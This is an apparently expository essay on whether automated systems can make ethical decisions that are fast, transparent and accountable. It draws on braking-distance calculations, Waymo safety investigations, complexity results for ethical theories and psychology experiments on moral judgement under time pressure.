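# Speed, Transparency and Accountability in Machine Ethical Decisions

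## What a fast, transparent and accountable ethical decision would be

Machine ethics is research that tries to make automated systems behave in morally acceptable ways. Speith (2024), in *Unlocking the Potential of Machine Ethics with Explainability*, describes it as a search for limits on behaviour that are precise enough to program into a machine. Some of the decisions involved can take time, such as matching kidney donors with patients across a hospital network. Others must be made within a second or so. Banks run software that halts a suspicious payment while the customer waits, and a driverless car may have less than a second to brake for someone on the road. The people affected by such a decision want it to be right, and they also want to know why the system made it and who answers for the result. It is unclear whether a machine can meet all of these demands in the time it has.

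### A car and a half-hidden pedestrian

Take an automated car travelling at 14 m/s, about 50 km/h, down a street with vans along the kerb. Between two of the vans its sensors pick up part of a shape that is probably a pedestrian about to step out. The distance the car needs in order to stop is

d = v·t + v²/(2b)

where v is the speed, t is the response time (from the first sensor signal until the brakes take hold) and b is the deceleration that the brakes produce. With b = 7 m/s², the braking term v²/(2b) comes to 14 m, however good the computer is. A response time of 0.5 s adds 7 m, so the car needs 21 m. A response time of 1.5 s adds 21 m, so it needs 35 m. Every extra tenth of a second costs 1.4 m.

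Now suppose that the pedestrian steps out 25 m ahead and the car can only brake, not steer around.

| Response time | Stopping distance | Result at 25 m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 s | 21 m | The car stops 4 m short |
| 1.0 s | 28 m | The car hits the pedestrian at 6.5 m/s (23 km/h) |
| 1.5 s | 35 m | The car hits the pedestrian at 11.8 m/s (43 km/h) |

*Latency* is the time from receiving the information to producing the decision. The response time in the formula is the latency plus the time the brakes need to act. The *deadline* is the moment after which a decision no longer affects what happens, and in this example it depends on the outcome being considered. To miss the pedestrian, the car must be braking within (25 − 14)/14 = 0.79 s. After that a collision is certain, but a late decision still changes how hard the car hits, until it reaches the pedestrian at about 1.8 s.

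If the pedestrian steps out less than 14 m away, faster computing cannot prevent the collision. Only a lower speed would have, so part of the decision is made before the emergency, when the car's speed is set. Braking distance shrinks with the square of the speed. At 10 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 s, the car stops in about 12 m.

A crash on 23 January 2026 raised this point. A driverless taxi operated by Alphabet's company Waymo hit a child who had run out from behind a tall SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026), Waymo said that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that by its own peer-reviewed model a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. This is Waymo's estimate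 about its own crash, and it takes the starting speed of 17 mph as given. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation. According to HotHardware's *Waymo Robotaxi Hits Child Near School, Triggering Federal Probe*, the regulator wanted to know whether the car had shown "appropriate caution", which includes whether 17 mph was a responsible speed with children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars around.

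### What makes the decision an ethical one

Almost any machine makes ethical decisions in the thin sense that it affects somebody's interests. The philosopher James Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) distinguishes four kinds of agent. An *ethical impact agent* is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design. Examples are a cash machine that must pay out the right amount and an alarm that warns pilots when the ground is near. Moor says these machines have "designed reflexes". An *explicit ethical agent* can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations, and work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. In Moor's phrase, it acts from ethics, not merely according to ethics. A *full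 ethical agent* would also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Moor thinks research can proceed without settling whether a machine could ever be one.

A car that brakes at full force whenever an object enters its path is an implicit ethical agent. A car that weighs the chance that the object is a person against the danger to its passengers and to a motorcyclist close behind is what Moor means by an explicit ethical agent. An observer might see no difference in how the two cars behave for years. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, concedes that the difference between the two kinds of agent may in some cases be only a matter of degree. This seems right, since a real vehicle is likely to combine fixed responses with some weighing of risks.

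He also thinks that aiming only for implicit agents is too modest. Speith's goal is less demanding. He wants machines to behave in ways that humans find more morally desirable, even if only slightly, because companies will deploy them anyway. By that standard, a good reflex is a success. The two disagree about whether a *sound* decision only requires the machine to do the right thing, or also requires it to take account of the facts that make that action right. A reflex may well do the right thing, but it cannot respond to a fact that its designers left out, such as the motorcyclist.

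To test whether a machine decides well, Moor considers comparing its decisions with those of people. But people disagree about ethics, so he puts more trust in asking the machine for a justification and assessing that. This makes explanation part of the test of ethical competence, and the test then relies heavily on the explanation being true.

### Transparency, explanation and accountability

A decision can be *transparent* before, during or after it is made. Transparency *before* means people can inspect how a system will decide. Engineers might, for example, run the car's software through thousands of simulated streets. Transparency *during* means people can follow a decision as the system makes it, which no human can do in half a second. Transparency *after* means people can reconstruct the decision, for instance from a log of what the sensors registered and which actions the software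 considered.

A system can offer one of these without the others, and different purposes call for different ones. Laws try to prevent harm and to allocate responsibility once it has occurred, and *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) points out that these aims may require different conceptions of transparency. Transparency after the event also depends on foresight. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) describes an "unwitting opacity" that arises when the people who build and run a system do not think to record what a later reviewer would need.

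A *faithful explanation* states what actually produced the decision, not just a plausible reason for it. If the car braked because a radar reading crossed a threshold, and nothing in its software distinguished pedestrians from dustbins, then "It braked to protect the pedestrian" is plausible but unfaithful. This is a weakness in Moor's test, because a machine could produce persuasive justifications unrelated to how it decides. Even true explanations carry some risk. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) warns that explanations of only a small piece of a complex system can mislead its users.

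*Accountability* is a relation between people or institutions. Mark Bovens's study of European government, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament, regulator or journalist. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Later writers on algorithms have widely adopted this definition. Scholars had debated whether consequences belong in it, and Bovens includes them because the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from volunteering information. He avoids the word "sanctions" because an ombudsman with no power to punish can still obtain redress. The actor can be an organisation, so the company that built or operates the car can be held to account instead of the car itself.

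Engineers often use the word "accountability" differently. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's public register of government AI systems, notes that in technical writing it means a system's capacity to trace and justify its outputs and to assign responsibility for them. On Bovens's definition, that capacity supplies evidence to a forum, but accountability also requires the forum itself.

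For this reason a system can be transparent without being accountable. Imagine that a carmaker publishes its braking software, its test results and a log of every emergency stop. Anyone may look, but no particular body has the job of looking, and the company owes nobody a reply. Bovens separates the two ideas because transparency need not involve scrutiny by a specific forum. A similar arrangement is common inside companies. *Five policy uses* observes that when only developers use the tools that make a system transparent, they provide the information, judge it and decide what should follow. Publication also achieves little if no reader can understand the material, a point that *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) takes from Ananny and Crawford.

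A decision can also be accountable without being fully transparent. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over violations of school bus safety rules (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The query concerns whether a 2025 software recall fixed the problem (Chen, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, 2026). The company is identifiable, the regulator has the standing to question it, and another recall is a possible consequence. Investigators can establish a good deal from records of what the cars did near buses, even if no one at the company or the regulator can say which step in the software sent a particular car past a particular bus. The company can still explain how it tested the software and why it kept the cars on the road, and the regulator can judge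 that explanation, though it would be less complete without that detail.

### Reasons for speed, and against it

Vincent Conitzer, in *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?* (2023), lists seven reasons for having machines make moral decisions. The first is speed. His example is a car that suddenly encounters an accident ahead and must either brake hard, at some risk to its occupants, or swerve and perhaps hit a car in the next lane. Returning control to the occupant would help little, because that person has not been watching the road. Cyberattacks pose the same difficulty. The other reasons are the number of decisions, the need to combine moral judgement with heavy computation (as in kidney exchanges), the machine's better grasp of consequences in some fields, a more transparent process, the poor judgement of people who are tired, drunk or personally involved, and cost.

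Conitzer pairs each of these reasons with its risks and does not claim that the reasons justify any particular use. The risks of speed are the most worrying. People can review a sample of decisions and catch errors if a company automates because it has millions of small decisions to make. But if it automates because no human is fast enough, nobody can review a decision before it takes effect, and Conitzer sees no inherent limit on how bad the consequences could be.

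Susser (2022) argues in *Decision Time* that speed can itself be a moral fault. He examines how long judgements take, when and how often they are made, and how the people judged experience them. If someone posts a threat to kill a friend, and later posts show that the friend had lured him to a surprise party, a filter that removes the threat immediately gets the case wrong. A faster processor would not help, because the posts that explain the threat do not exist yet. Frequent judgement does a different kind of harm. A credit score that changes with every transaction gives people less room to make up for a bad week than one that changes monthly. People also need time to understand a decision before they can contest it, so speed reduces accountability as well as accuracy.

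Some of the time saved is also illusory. Social media companies automated moderation, then had to add slow appeal procedures when users demanded the right to contest decisions. Susser calls this displacement. In other cases, speed changes an institution's priorities. When Indiana automated its welfare enrolment, the contract had metrics for how fast call centres responded but not for whether they judged eligibility correctly. Slowness can also become a privilege. Facebook gave celebrities and politicians a more deliberate human review before it removed their posts, while ordinary users got quicker decisions.

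Susser says he does not think speed is always bad, and he grants that real decisions have deadlines. But in most of his examples, an organisation chose the deadline. A platform could hold a doubtful post for an hour, though this would do some harm if the post is harmful. A car about to hit a pedestrian cannot delay its decision. His argument is therefore weaker for emergency braking than for moderation or welfare, but it still applies, because whoever sets the car's speed also sets its deadline. To stop within 25 m, the car in the example has 0.79 s to start braking at 14 m/s and 1.79 s at 10 m/s.

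### An argument that the demands conflict

These positions suggest an argument that a machine cannot meet every demand at once, though none of the works above states it in this form.

1. A sound ethical decision weighs the particulars of the case.
2. Weighing them can take longer than the deadline allows.
3. A machine that cannot weigh them in time must use a stored response.
4. Accountability needs the reasons for the decision.
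5. A stored response gives no usable reasons.

So fast machine decisions are either unsound or unaccountable.

The "either … or" is there because premises 1 to 3 alone imply that the decision is unsound. Premises 4 and 5 are for readers who reject premise 1 and agree with Speith that a reflex is good enough if it does the right thing. Those readers still have to explain how anyone could be accountable for it.

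Susser's surprise party example supports Premise 1, but the premise doesn't specify when the weighing must happen. If designers can do it beforehand and store the result (*deliberating in advance*), a stored response might incorporate that weighing. Premise 2 is only that weighing *can* take too long. Speith lists computational limits among the risks of machine ethics, but deciding whether to brake may be quick even when choosing among several people at uncertain risk is not. The conclusion is too strong as a claim about all fast decisions, because it applies only to those in which the weighing takes too long.

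The stored response in premise 3 can be a *rule*, an explicit statement that a kind of action is required, permitted or forbidden in a kind of situation. It can also be a *constraint*, a limit that every action must satisfy while the system pursues some other goal. Or it may be a *learned preference*, a tendency to favour some actions over others that the system acquired from examples of human judgment or from feedback. Designers can also add a *fallback action*, which the system takes when no valid decision arrives before the deadline. For the car, this might be braking in a straight line. Constraints and learned preferences usually leave some work for *run time*, when the system is operating and making decisions, so the choice between weighing and retrieving is less stark than premise 3 implies.

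On premise 4, Speith reports that a central motive for making machines explainable is to attribute responsibility better. But Bovens's actor has to justify its own conduct. If the actor is a company, the forum may want the company's reasons for installing that response, and the company had months to think about those. Premise 5 faces a direct objection from Conitzer, who counts a clear policy, fixed in advance, among the things that make a process *more* transparent than case-by-case human judgement. A carmaker that stored the rule "brake fully for any probable pedestrian" can defend it in a sentence. But premise 5 is much harder to dismiss if the carmaker stored a learned preference, spread over millions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand.

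## How much computation an ethical decision needs

Premise 2 of that argument is that weighing the particulars of a case can take longer than the deadline allows. The time needed depends on the size of the case and, above all, on how fast the work grows as the case gets bigger. Computational complexity theory studies this growth by counting the elementary steps a method takes as a function of n, the size of the input. This count doesn't depend on the speed of any one computer.

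### Thirty interventions in a flood

Suppose a river is about to flood a town, and an automated control system can carry out any combination of 30 interventions, such as opening a sluice, closing a road or cutting the power to a district. If each intervention helped or harmed people by a fixed amount, regardless of what else the system did, the system would need only 30 checks, one per intervention, to choose those that do more good than harm.

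But the effects interact. Closing the riverside road protects drivers, and opening the sluice protects the town centre by flooding the only other road, but doing both strands the ambulances. If the interactions follow no pattern the system can use, it has to evaluate every combination to be certain of finding the best. Excluding the option of doing nothing, n interventions give 2ⁿ − 1 combinations. For n = 30 that is 1,073,741,823, and each further intervention roughly doubles the number.

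| Interventions (n) | Steps if the work grew as n² | Combinations (2ⁿ − 1) | Time to check them all at a billion per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 100 | 1,023 | 1 microsecond |
| 30 | 900 | 1.07 billion | 1.07 seconds |
| 40 | 1,600 | 1.10 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 50 | 2,500 | 1.13 quadrillion | 13 days |
| 60 | 3,600 | 1.15 quintillion | 37 years |

Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, makes the same point with a salad bar, where sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple are each delicious but disgusting together. (He says that evaluating every combination of 60 ingredients would take 37 billion years, which is right for one salad per second but not for the billion per second he specifies.) Faster hardware helps little. At a billion evaluations per second, the car in the earlier example could evaluate every combination of 29 interacting options in its 0.79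 s. A computer a thousand times faster would raise that to 39.

Growth such as n² or n³ is *polynomial*, and computer scientists usually call a problem *tractable* if some method solves it in polynomial time. Growth such as 2ⁿ is *exponential*. Many problems that seem to need exponential time have solutions that are easy to check. The flood system can quickly check whether a particular combination keeps at least 5,000 people safe, even though finding such a combination may take a very long search. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time. A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for all of them. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, though this is unproven. Stenseke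 classifies choosing the best combination as NP-hard.

*PSPACE* is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A typical example is the planning problem of deciding whether any sequence of actions leads from the present state to a goal. The shortest sequence may be exponentially long, so there may be no short solution to check. The hardest problems in this class are called *PSPACE-complete*.

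### Where the difficulty comes from

Stenseke asks how long it takes, in the worst case, to compute exact answers to the questions that ethical theories raise. He begins with consequentialism, the family of theories on which outcomes determine whether an action is right. To isolate the computation needed to compare outcomes, he first assumes that the machine has an oracle that returns the moral value of any action or plan in a single step. Choosing the best of n single actions then takes n queries, and choosing the best plan of at most two actions takes a number of queries that grows as n². If plans can be of any length, the growth is exponential, and if the order of the actions also matters, it is factorial, which is faster still. Four possible actions give 15 plans when order is irrelevant and 64 when it matters, while ten actions give 1,023 and 9,864,100.

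Real machines have no such oracle, so they must also work out what their actions would cause. A common tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows join variables and each variable's probability depends on the variables that point to it. Stenseke's example has eight variables, including whether it is a public holiday, whether the train operators are stressed and whether somebody pulls a lever to divert a runaway trolley. If the arrows form a simple chain, computing a probability takes polynomial time. For networks of arbitrary shape, both computing and approximating it are NP-hard. Designers can use a simple network, but it may leave out causes that matter.

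The machine also observes only part of a changing world. In the standard model, it keeps a probability for each state the world might be in and chooses actions partly for what they would reveal. Finding the best policy over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete. With no final step, the problem is *undecidable*, meaning no algorithm can solve every case, however long it runs. Stenseke illustrates a related problem with a kindergarten manager who has fewer babysitters than children. While the babysitters watch some children, the others move around unobserved. For the general version of this problem, it is PSPACE-hard even to tell whether the best policy achieves anything, which rules out a guaranteed approximation.

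Other agents require more computation, because what they do depends on what they expect the machine to do, which depends on what they think it expects of them, and so on. If the machine considers four models of other agents at each of four levels of "she thinks that I think", it has 4⁴ = 256 partially observed problems to solve, each PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is finite.

Deontology, which judges actions by duties or rules, seems to need less computation. A machine that stores an action for every situation can look up the answer in constant time, meaning that the number of steps does not grow with the input. Stenseke says this works only if the machine identifies the situation correctly and the stored action is appropriate in every instance of it. He thinks both conditions are immensely hard to satisfy. If the Golden Rule is read as requiring a machine to check each possible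 action against the preferences of everyone affected, then two actions, five preferences per person and eight billion people require 80 billion checks, which would take about 80 seconds at a billion per second. The number of checks grows only polynomially, but 80 seconds is still far too long for the car. The larger obstacle is that nobody knows these preferences.

Stenseke concludes from these results that "perfect moral machines are impossible", but he holds the machine to a high standard. The results support the claim that no machine can guarantee the best action, in realistic time, in every case that could arise under these theories. Some of the results also depend on the unproven belief about NP. They don't settle whether a machine could act well in a particular setting, and Stenseke accepts that machines may do better than people on a range of tasks related to ethical decisions. The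 same limits apply to people, to the extent that people decide by computing.

### Why two analyses of deontology disagree

Complexity results for deontology seem to contradict each other. In *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, Reynolds (2005) defined a condition that an action must satisfy under each of several theories and analysed how long it takes to meet that condition. Reynolds found consequentialism and deontology equally complex, and hedonism less so. According to Stenseke and Balkenius (2022), in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, Reynolds found that both of the harder theories require exponential time in the worst case. But in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) found that a deontological check takes time proportional to the length of the plan, while a check for utilitarianism, the form of consequentialism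 that tells agents to maximise overall welfare, is PSPACE-complete. They reported similar results in a longer article in 2020.

The disagreement comes from what each problem takes as given. Lindner and colleagues give the machine a finished plan and a table of moral values. In their model of the footbridge case, where pushing a man off a bridge would stop a trolley that is about to kill five people, "push" has a value of −1. In the version where a bystander can divert the trolley with a lever, "pull" has a value of 0. The deontological test checks each action in the plan and rejects the plan if any action has a negative value. The utilitarian test must establish that no other reachable state is better than the one the plan leads to, so it has to consider what every other plan could achieve.

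The deontological check therefore takes little computation because somebody has already decided which actions are wrong. If the machine had to work this out itself, say by checking whether everybody could accept the principle behind the push, it might need much more computation. Reynolds's result is to be expected if his condition for deontology includes some of that work.

The other principles that Lindner and colleagues analyse suggest that the computation a test needs depends less on which ethical theory it comes from than on whether it compares the plan with alternatives. In their formal version of Isaac Asimov's law that a robot must not cause harm, or allow it through inaction, a plan fails if any alternative plan would have avoided a harm that it leaves in place. Checking this is PSPACE-complete, as hard as the utilitarian test. A milder rule against causing harm requires the machine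 to work out what would have happened if it had left out any subset of its own actions, which for a plan with 30 actions means over a billion versions. The test of whether a plan's final state contains more good than bad is also about consequences, but it takes only polynomial time because it looks at one plan.

*Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026), a formal treatment of lying and truthfulness, similarly distinguishes local from global criteria. A program can apply local criteria while it generates a decision and computes the consequences, but global criteria need an additional layer that represents the situations being compared. So premise 2 is more plausible if a sound decision must be the best available than if it only has to pass a test that doesn't compare it with alternatives.

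### Small cases and good-enough answers

A worst-case result describes the hardest inputs of each size, which a machine may rarely or never encounter. Stenseke accepts that intractability matters little if the input is sure to stay small. A car that can brake at three strengths and steer in three directions has nine options. Comparing them takes almost no time, though predicting where everyone else on the street will go may take longer. The formal definition of tractability is also only a rough guide to speed, since a method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as tractable but is too slow to use. Some NP-hard problems have methods whose running time grows exponentially with only one part of the input, such as the number of interventions that interact strongly, and polynomially with the rest.

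A machine might also use an approximate answer. For many NP-hard problems, a polynomial method can guarantee an answer within a fixed distance of the best. Stenseke concentrates on exact answers partly because he doubts that anyone can say in general what distance is acceptable. For example, it is unclear whether an approximation with a moral value of 50 is good enough when the best action has a value of 100. The doubt is fair, but it doesn't seem to be a reason to insist on the optimum. People rarely blame an ambulance dispatcher for failing to find the best of a billion allocations. What counts as acceptable is an ethical choice that designers can make and defend in advance, and on Speith's modest standard, a machine that behaves somewhat better than it otherwise would has achieved something. The more serious difficulty is that some of the problems above, including inference in arbitrary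 networks, are also hard to approximate.

More computation can lead to worse conduct. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Perfectly rational players who know they will play exactly 100 rounds reason backwards from the last round and betray each other in every round. Stenseke cites a 1985 result by Abraham Neyman that cooperation can be stable if the players have too little memory to count the rounds.

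Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, examine what a machine gives up when it cannot compute everything. They model a moral situation as a network of people or groups who affect one another. *Breadth*, b, is the number of people or groups that the machine represents separately, plus the number of links between them. *Depth*, H, is the number of steps ahead that it follows the consequences. Following a single course of action takes work proportional to H × b. Comparing every course of action may multiply this by an exponential factor, although the growth can stay polynomial if people mostly affect only their neighbours. Their simplified model leaves out the exponential search and requires that

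αb + βbHᵖ ≤ B

where B is the computing budget, α and β set the costs of representing the network and simulating it, and p (at least 1) sets how steeply the cost rises with depth. If p = 1 and the budget is large, a machine that doubles its breadth can look only about half as far ahead.

The example is a small social network with two extremists, two moderates and one user who connects them. A moderation system can sanction only the extremists or both the extremists and the connector. Higher scores mean greater welfare.

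| Steps ahead | Sanction extremists only | Sanction connector too |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A system that looks only two steps ahead sanctions the connector, even though this is the worse option in the long run, because the resulting resentment takes longer to build up. Too little breadth causes the same damage. If the system treats the extremists and the connector as a single unit, it cannot sanction only the extremists, however far ahead it looks.

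These figures come from an invented network of five people, and the trade-off between breadth and depth follows from a formula for computational effort, chosen by Kanwal and colleagues for its simplicity. They also treat ethical theories as different ways to approximate one underlying measure of welfare, and admit that this caricatures the theories. Many deontologists would object more strongly that the rule against pushing the man off the bridge isn't a shortcut to a welfare calculation, so a faster computer would give no reason to drop it. But the example does illustrate how a machine that runs out of time may give a definite answer that a little more foresight would have reversed.

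### Deliberating in advance

An old objection to consequentialism is that it defeats itself, because a person who stopped to calculate the effects of every act would do less good than one who did not. *Consequentialism and decision procedures* (Ord, 2005) explains that many consequentialists reply that this confuses a criterion of rightness, which defines what makes an act right, with a decision procedure. Consequentialism provides the criterion, and under it people should decide in whatever way leads to the best outcome, which may involve little or no calculation. Rule consequentialism makes rules part of the criterion itself, so that an act is right if it follows the rules that would do the most good if people generally followed them. Either view could justify deliberating in advance.

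If the full weighing takes time D, a lookup takes time L, and the same situation comes up k times, then weighing once and looking up the result afterwards takes roughly D/k + L per occasion, instead of D. For a machine with a deadline, the average matters less than the latency, which falls from D to L. The weighing could take a month, provided that it finishes before the situation arises.

Stenseke and Balkenius tested this idea in a simulation. They built ten situations, each with a set of possible actions, and gave each action a random consequence value between −40 and +40. The programs had to learn these values by acting. The experimenters counted the steps that each of three algorithms took over 300 decisions.

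*ConsExplore* tries every action in a situation, saves the values, and from then on compares all of them each time the situation returns. *ConsExploit* repeats any action that it has found to have a positive value, so it is much faster, but it settles for satisfactory results. *ConsExploreDeo* works as follows:

1. It checks whether it has a rule for the present situation. If so, it carries out the action in the rule and stops.
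2. If not, it tries the actions that it has not yet tried and saves the value of each.
3. It goes through the saved values to find the highest.
4. It carries out the action with that value and saves the action as the rule for the situation.

Like ConsExplore, it reached the optimal values, but with only about a twentieth of the computation. Stenseke and Balkenius describe this as, in effect, a form of rule consequentialism. That seems slightly generous, since each rule records the best act in a single situation, while rule consequentialists usually mean general rules for a whole community.

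The saving also depends on how often situations repeat. With 300 decisions and ten situations, each situation came up 30 times on average. If every situation were new, the rules would save nothing. Learning by trial also means carrying out the bad actions at least once, and Stenseke and Balkenius recommend exploration only where no action is devastating. A carmaker would have to run the trials in simulation.

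Storing decisions in advance moves the exponential growth from computing time to memory. If 30 yes-or-no facts can each make a moral difference, a table with one action for each possible situation needs over a billion entries. Designers can avoid this by writing rules that cover many situations, but a rule is more likely to be wrong for some of them, such as an emergency stop with a motorcyclist close behind. Kanwal and colleagues make a similar point about learned dispositions, which they liken to virtues. These dispositions move the computation into training and are efficient under extreme time pressure, but they are sensitive to context.

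Even with a perfect rule, a machine must still recognise the situation. Stenseke and Balkenius concede that in a real system, the time spent on the ethical part may be insignificant compared with the resources needed for sensing and training. A self-driving car with specialised sensors and vast training data might settle a question about collision priorities almost at once. They doubt that there is an obvious way to compare the resources needed to train a machine to behave well, which depend partly on how many examples it needs, with those needed to work out an answer on the spot. The implications for premise 2 are mixed. The moral comparison may be quick, but establishing one of the particulars the machine has to weigh, such as that a pedestrian is about to step out, may take most of the available time.

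Storing only the chosen action also discards information. Suppose that the rule for some situation is "do action 2". The three actions might have had values of +29, +31 and +5, so that action 2 barely beat action 1. Or the values might have been −38, +3 and −12, so that action 2 was the only one that did any good. The rule is the same in both cases. It does not show which alternatives the program considered, how close the choice was, or what would have changed it. And if the consequences of action 2 later get worse, the program will not notice, because it stops at step 1. (ConsExplore, as written, has the same weakness, since it saves a value only the first time it tries an action.)

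The simulation saves the values at step 2, separately from the rule. An operator can use them to show a reviewer the comparison behind each rule. An operator who deletes them to save memory can show only that the program followed the rule. Keeping them would not slow the program, because it never reads them once it has a rule. The simulation's values are random numbers, but a carmaker's would be estimates of injury and death, so a reviewer would also need to know where those estimates came from.

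## How people judge under time pressure, and how far the comparison holds

People also make moral decisions too quickly to compare the options, and they have no saved values to show a reviewer. *Time and moral judgment* (Suter and Hertwig, 2011) retells the story of Wesley Autrey, a construction worker who in 2007 saw a man fall onto the tracks of the New York subway as a train was coming in. Autrey had a fraction of a second to decide, and he threw himself on top of the man and held him down in the trench between the rails. Both survived. He explained afterwards, "I just saw someone who needed help".

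Few people would fault Autrey's decision because he did not weigh the alternatives, or reject his explanation because it is one sentence long. If people can decide well instantly and explain the decision afterwards, perhaps a machine can too. That depends on how good human judgment is under time pressure, and on how closely a machine's stored response resembles it.

### Fast and slow moral thinking

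The psychologist Joshua Greene and his collaborators developed the best-known theory of how people reach moral judgments at different speeds. According to their *dual-process theory*, automatic emotional responses drive characteristically deontological judgments, such as disapproval of killing one person to save several. Controlled reasoning drives characteristically utilitarian judgments, such as approval of the same killing. The theory grew out of a puzzle about trolley cases. Most people would divert a runaway trolley with a lever but would not push a man off a footbridge to stop it, although each act kills one person and saves five. On Greene's account, the thought of pushing someone triggers a negative emotional response that reasoning rarely overrides. Overriding it takes time, so people in a hurry should be more likely to call the push wrong.

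The philosopher R. M. Hare had also divided moral thinking in two, in *Moral Thinking* (1981). At the *intuitive* level, people apply fairly simple principles they learned growing up, without working out the consequences. At the *critical* level, they reason as utilitarians about which principles to adopt and what to do when principles conflict. Hare imagined an "archangel" with complete knowledge and no bias, who would need only critical thinking, and a "prole" capable only of intuitive thinking. Real people fall between the two. Hare's view also supports deliberating in advance.

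Greene makes a claim about what causes people's judgments, which experiments could refute, while Hare makes a claim about how people ought to think. If hurried people turned out to be just as utilitarian as unhurried ones, that would undermine Greene's theory but not affect Hare's advice. Even if emotion does produce the judgment that pushing the man is wrong, the judgment may still be correct. Greene has drawn normative conclusions from his research, but these require a further premise about when automatic responses deserve trust.

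Slow moral thinking may not always be utilitarian. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) asked people about jumping the queue at a deli, an airport and a bathroom, and analysed 301 sets of answers. In one of their examples, a customer who has dropped his soup spoon can probably go to the front for a new one, but a customer who wants a soda cannot, even if serving him would take no longer than pouring someone a glass of tap water. Awad and colleagues propose that people follow the rule by fast thinking and use slow thinking to decide when to override it, sometimes by comparing outcomes and sometimes by asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same. The experiment did not vary how long people had to answer, and Awad and colleagues say more evidence is needed that asking what would happen if everyone did the same is slow thinking.

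### Experiments with less time or less attention

An early test of Greene's theory limited people's attention rather than their time. In *Cognitive Load Selectively Interferes with Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, Greene, Morelli and colleagues (2007) had 82 participants read dilemmas like the footbridge case while digits scrolled across the screen. In one condition, participants also had to press a key whenever a 5 appeared. This extra task slowed judgments in favour of the killing by an average of 0.75 s but did not affect the speed of judgments against it, which fits the theory. However, just as many people approved of the killing with the extra task as without it, which the theory did not predict.

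Suter and Hertwig were the first to vary response time directly. In their first experiment, 67 psychology students read ten dilemmas and said whether the proposed act was morally right. Half had at most 8 seconds to answer once the question appeared, with a countdown on the screen. The others had to wait 3 minutes before answering. Hurried students approved less often of killing someone by hand as a means of saving others, for example by throwing a passenger out of an overcrowded lifeboat. Time made no clear difference in the other dilemmas.

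A second experiment, with 80 students, had no fixed time limits. Suter and Hertwig told half the students to answer quickly and intuitively and the rest to deliberate for as long as they liked. Approval of killing by hand was 50% in the quick group and 68% in the other, almost the same result as in the first experiment. Another 34 students did a distracting task for 3 minutes and then answered intuitively. They approved 69% of the time, as often as the students who had spent the 3 minutes deliberating. Suter and Hertwig suggest that unconscious thought had overridden the first reaction. The first reaction may instead have faded, in which case the delay mattered rather than the reasoning.

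A much larger study did not confirm the pattern. Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016), in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, gave four dilemmas to 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. One group had to answer each dilemma within 35 seconds, and the other had to wait 35 seconds before answering.

| Dilemma | Approved of the harmful act, hurried | Approved, unhurried | Statistically significant |
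| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suter and Hertwig: killing by hand as a means | 48% | 69% | Yes |
| Suter and Hertwig: harm by hand as a side effect | 79% | 74% | No |
| Suter and Hertwig: impersonal harm | 58% | 65% | No |
| Tinghög and colleagues: footbridge | 25% | 15% | Yes |
| Tinghög and colleagues: lifeboat | 46% | 51% | Borderline |
| Tinghög and colleagues: lever | 66% | 59% | Yes |
| Tinghög and colleagues: diverting deadly fumes in a hospital | 59% | 55% | No |

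The figures for Suter and Hertwig come from their first experiment. In the footbridge case, which inspired the theory, hurried people were *more* willing to push the man. Averaged over the four dilemmas, approval was 48.6% with the time limit and 45.3% with the delay, a difference that could easily be chance. A separate experiment with 311 students used distraction instead of a time limit and also found no overall effect.

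The 35 s limit could have put participants under time pressure because it covered reading as well as answering. Suter and Hertwig's students took about 27 s just to read a dilemma. If these participants read at a similar speed, they had about 8 s left to answer, as in the earlier experiment.

Bago and De Neys (2019) tried to capture people's first reactions by asking for the first answer that came to mind and then for a second one after careful thought. In one of the studies, participants gave the first answer under a time limit and while remembering a pattern of dots. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025) reports that about 11% of the pairs of answers moved from the deontological option to the utilitarian one, as Greene's theory would predict, while in about 74% both answers were utilitarian. Roughly seven in eight people who ended with a utilitarian answer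 had therefore started with one, so they did not need slow reasoning to correct their first reaction.

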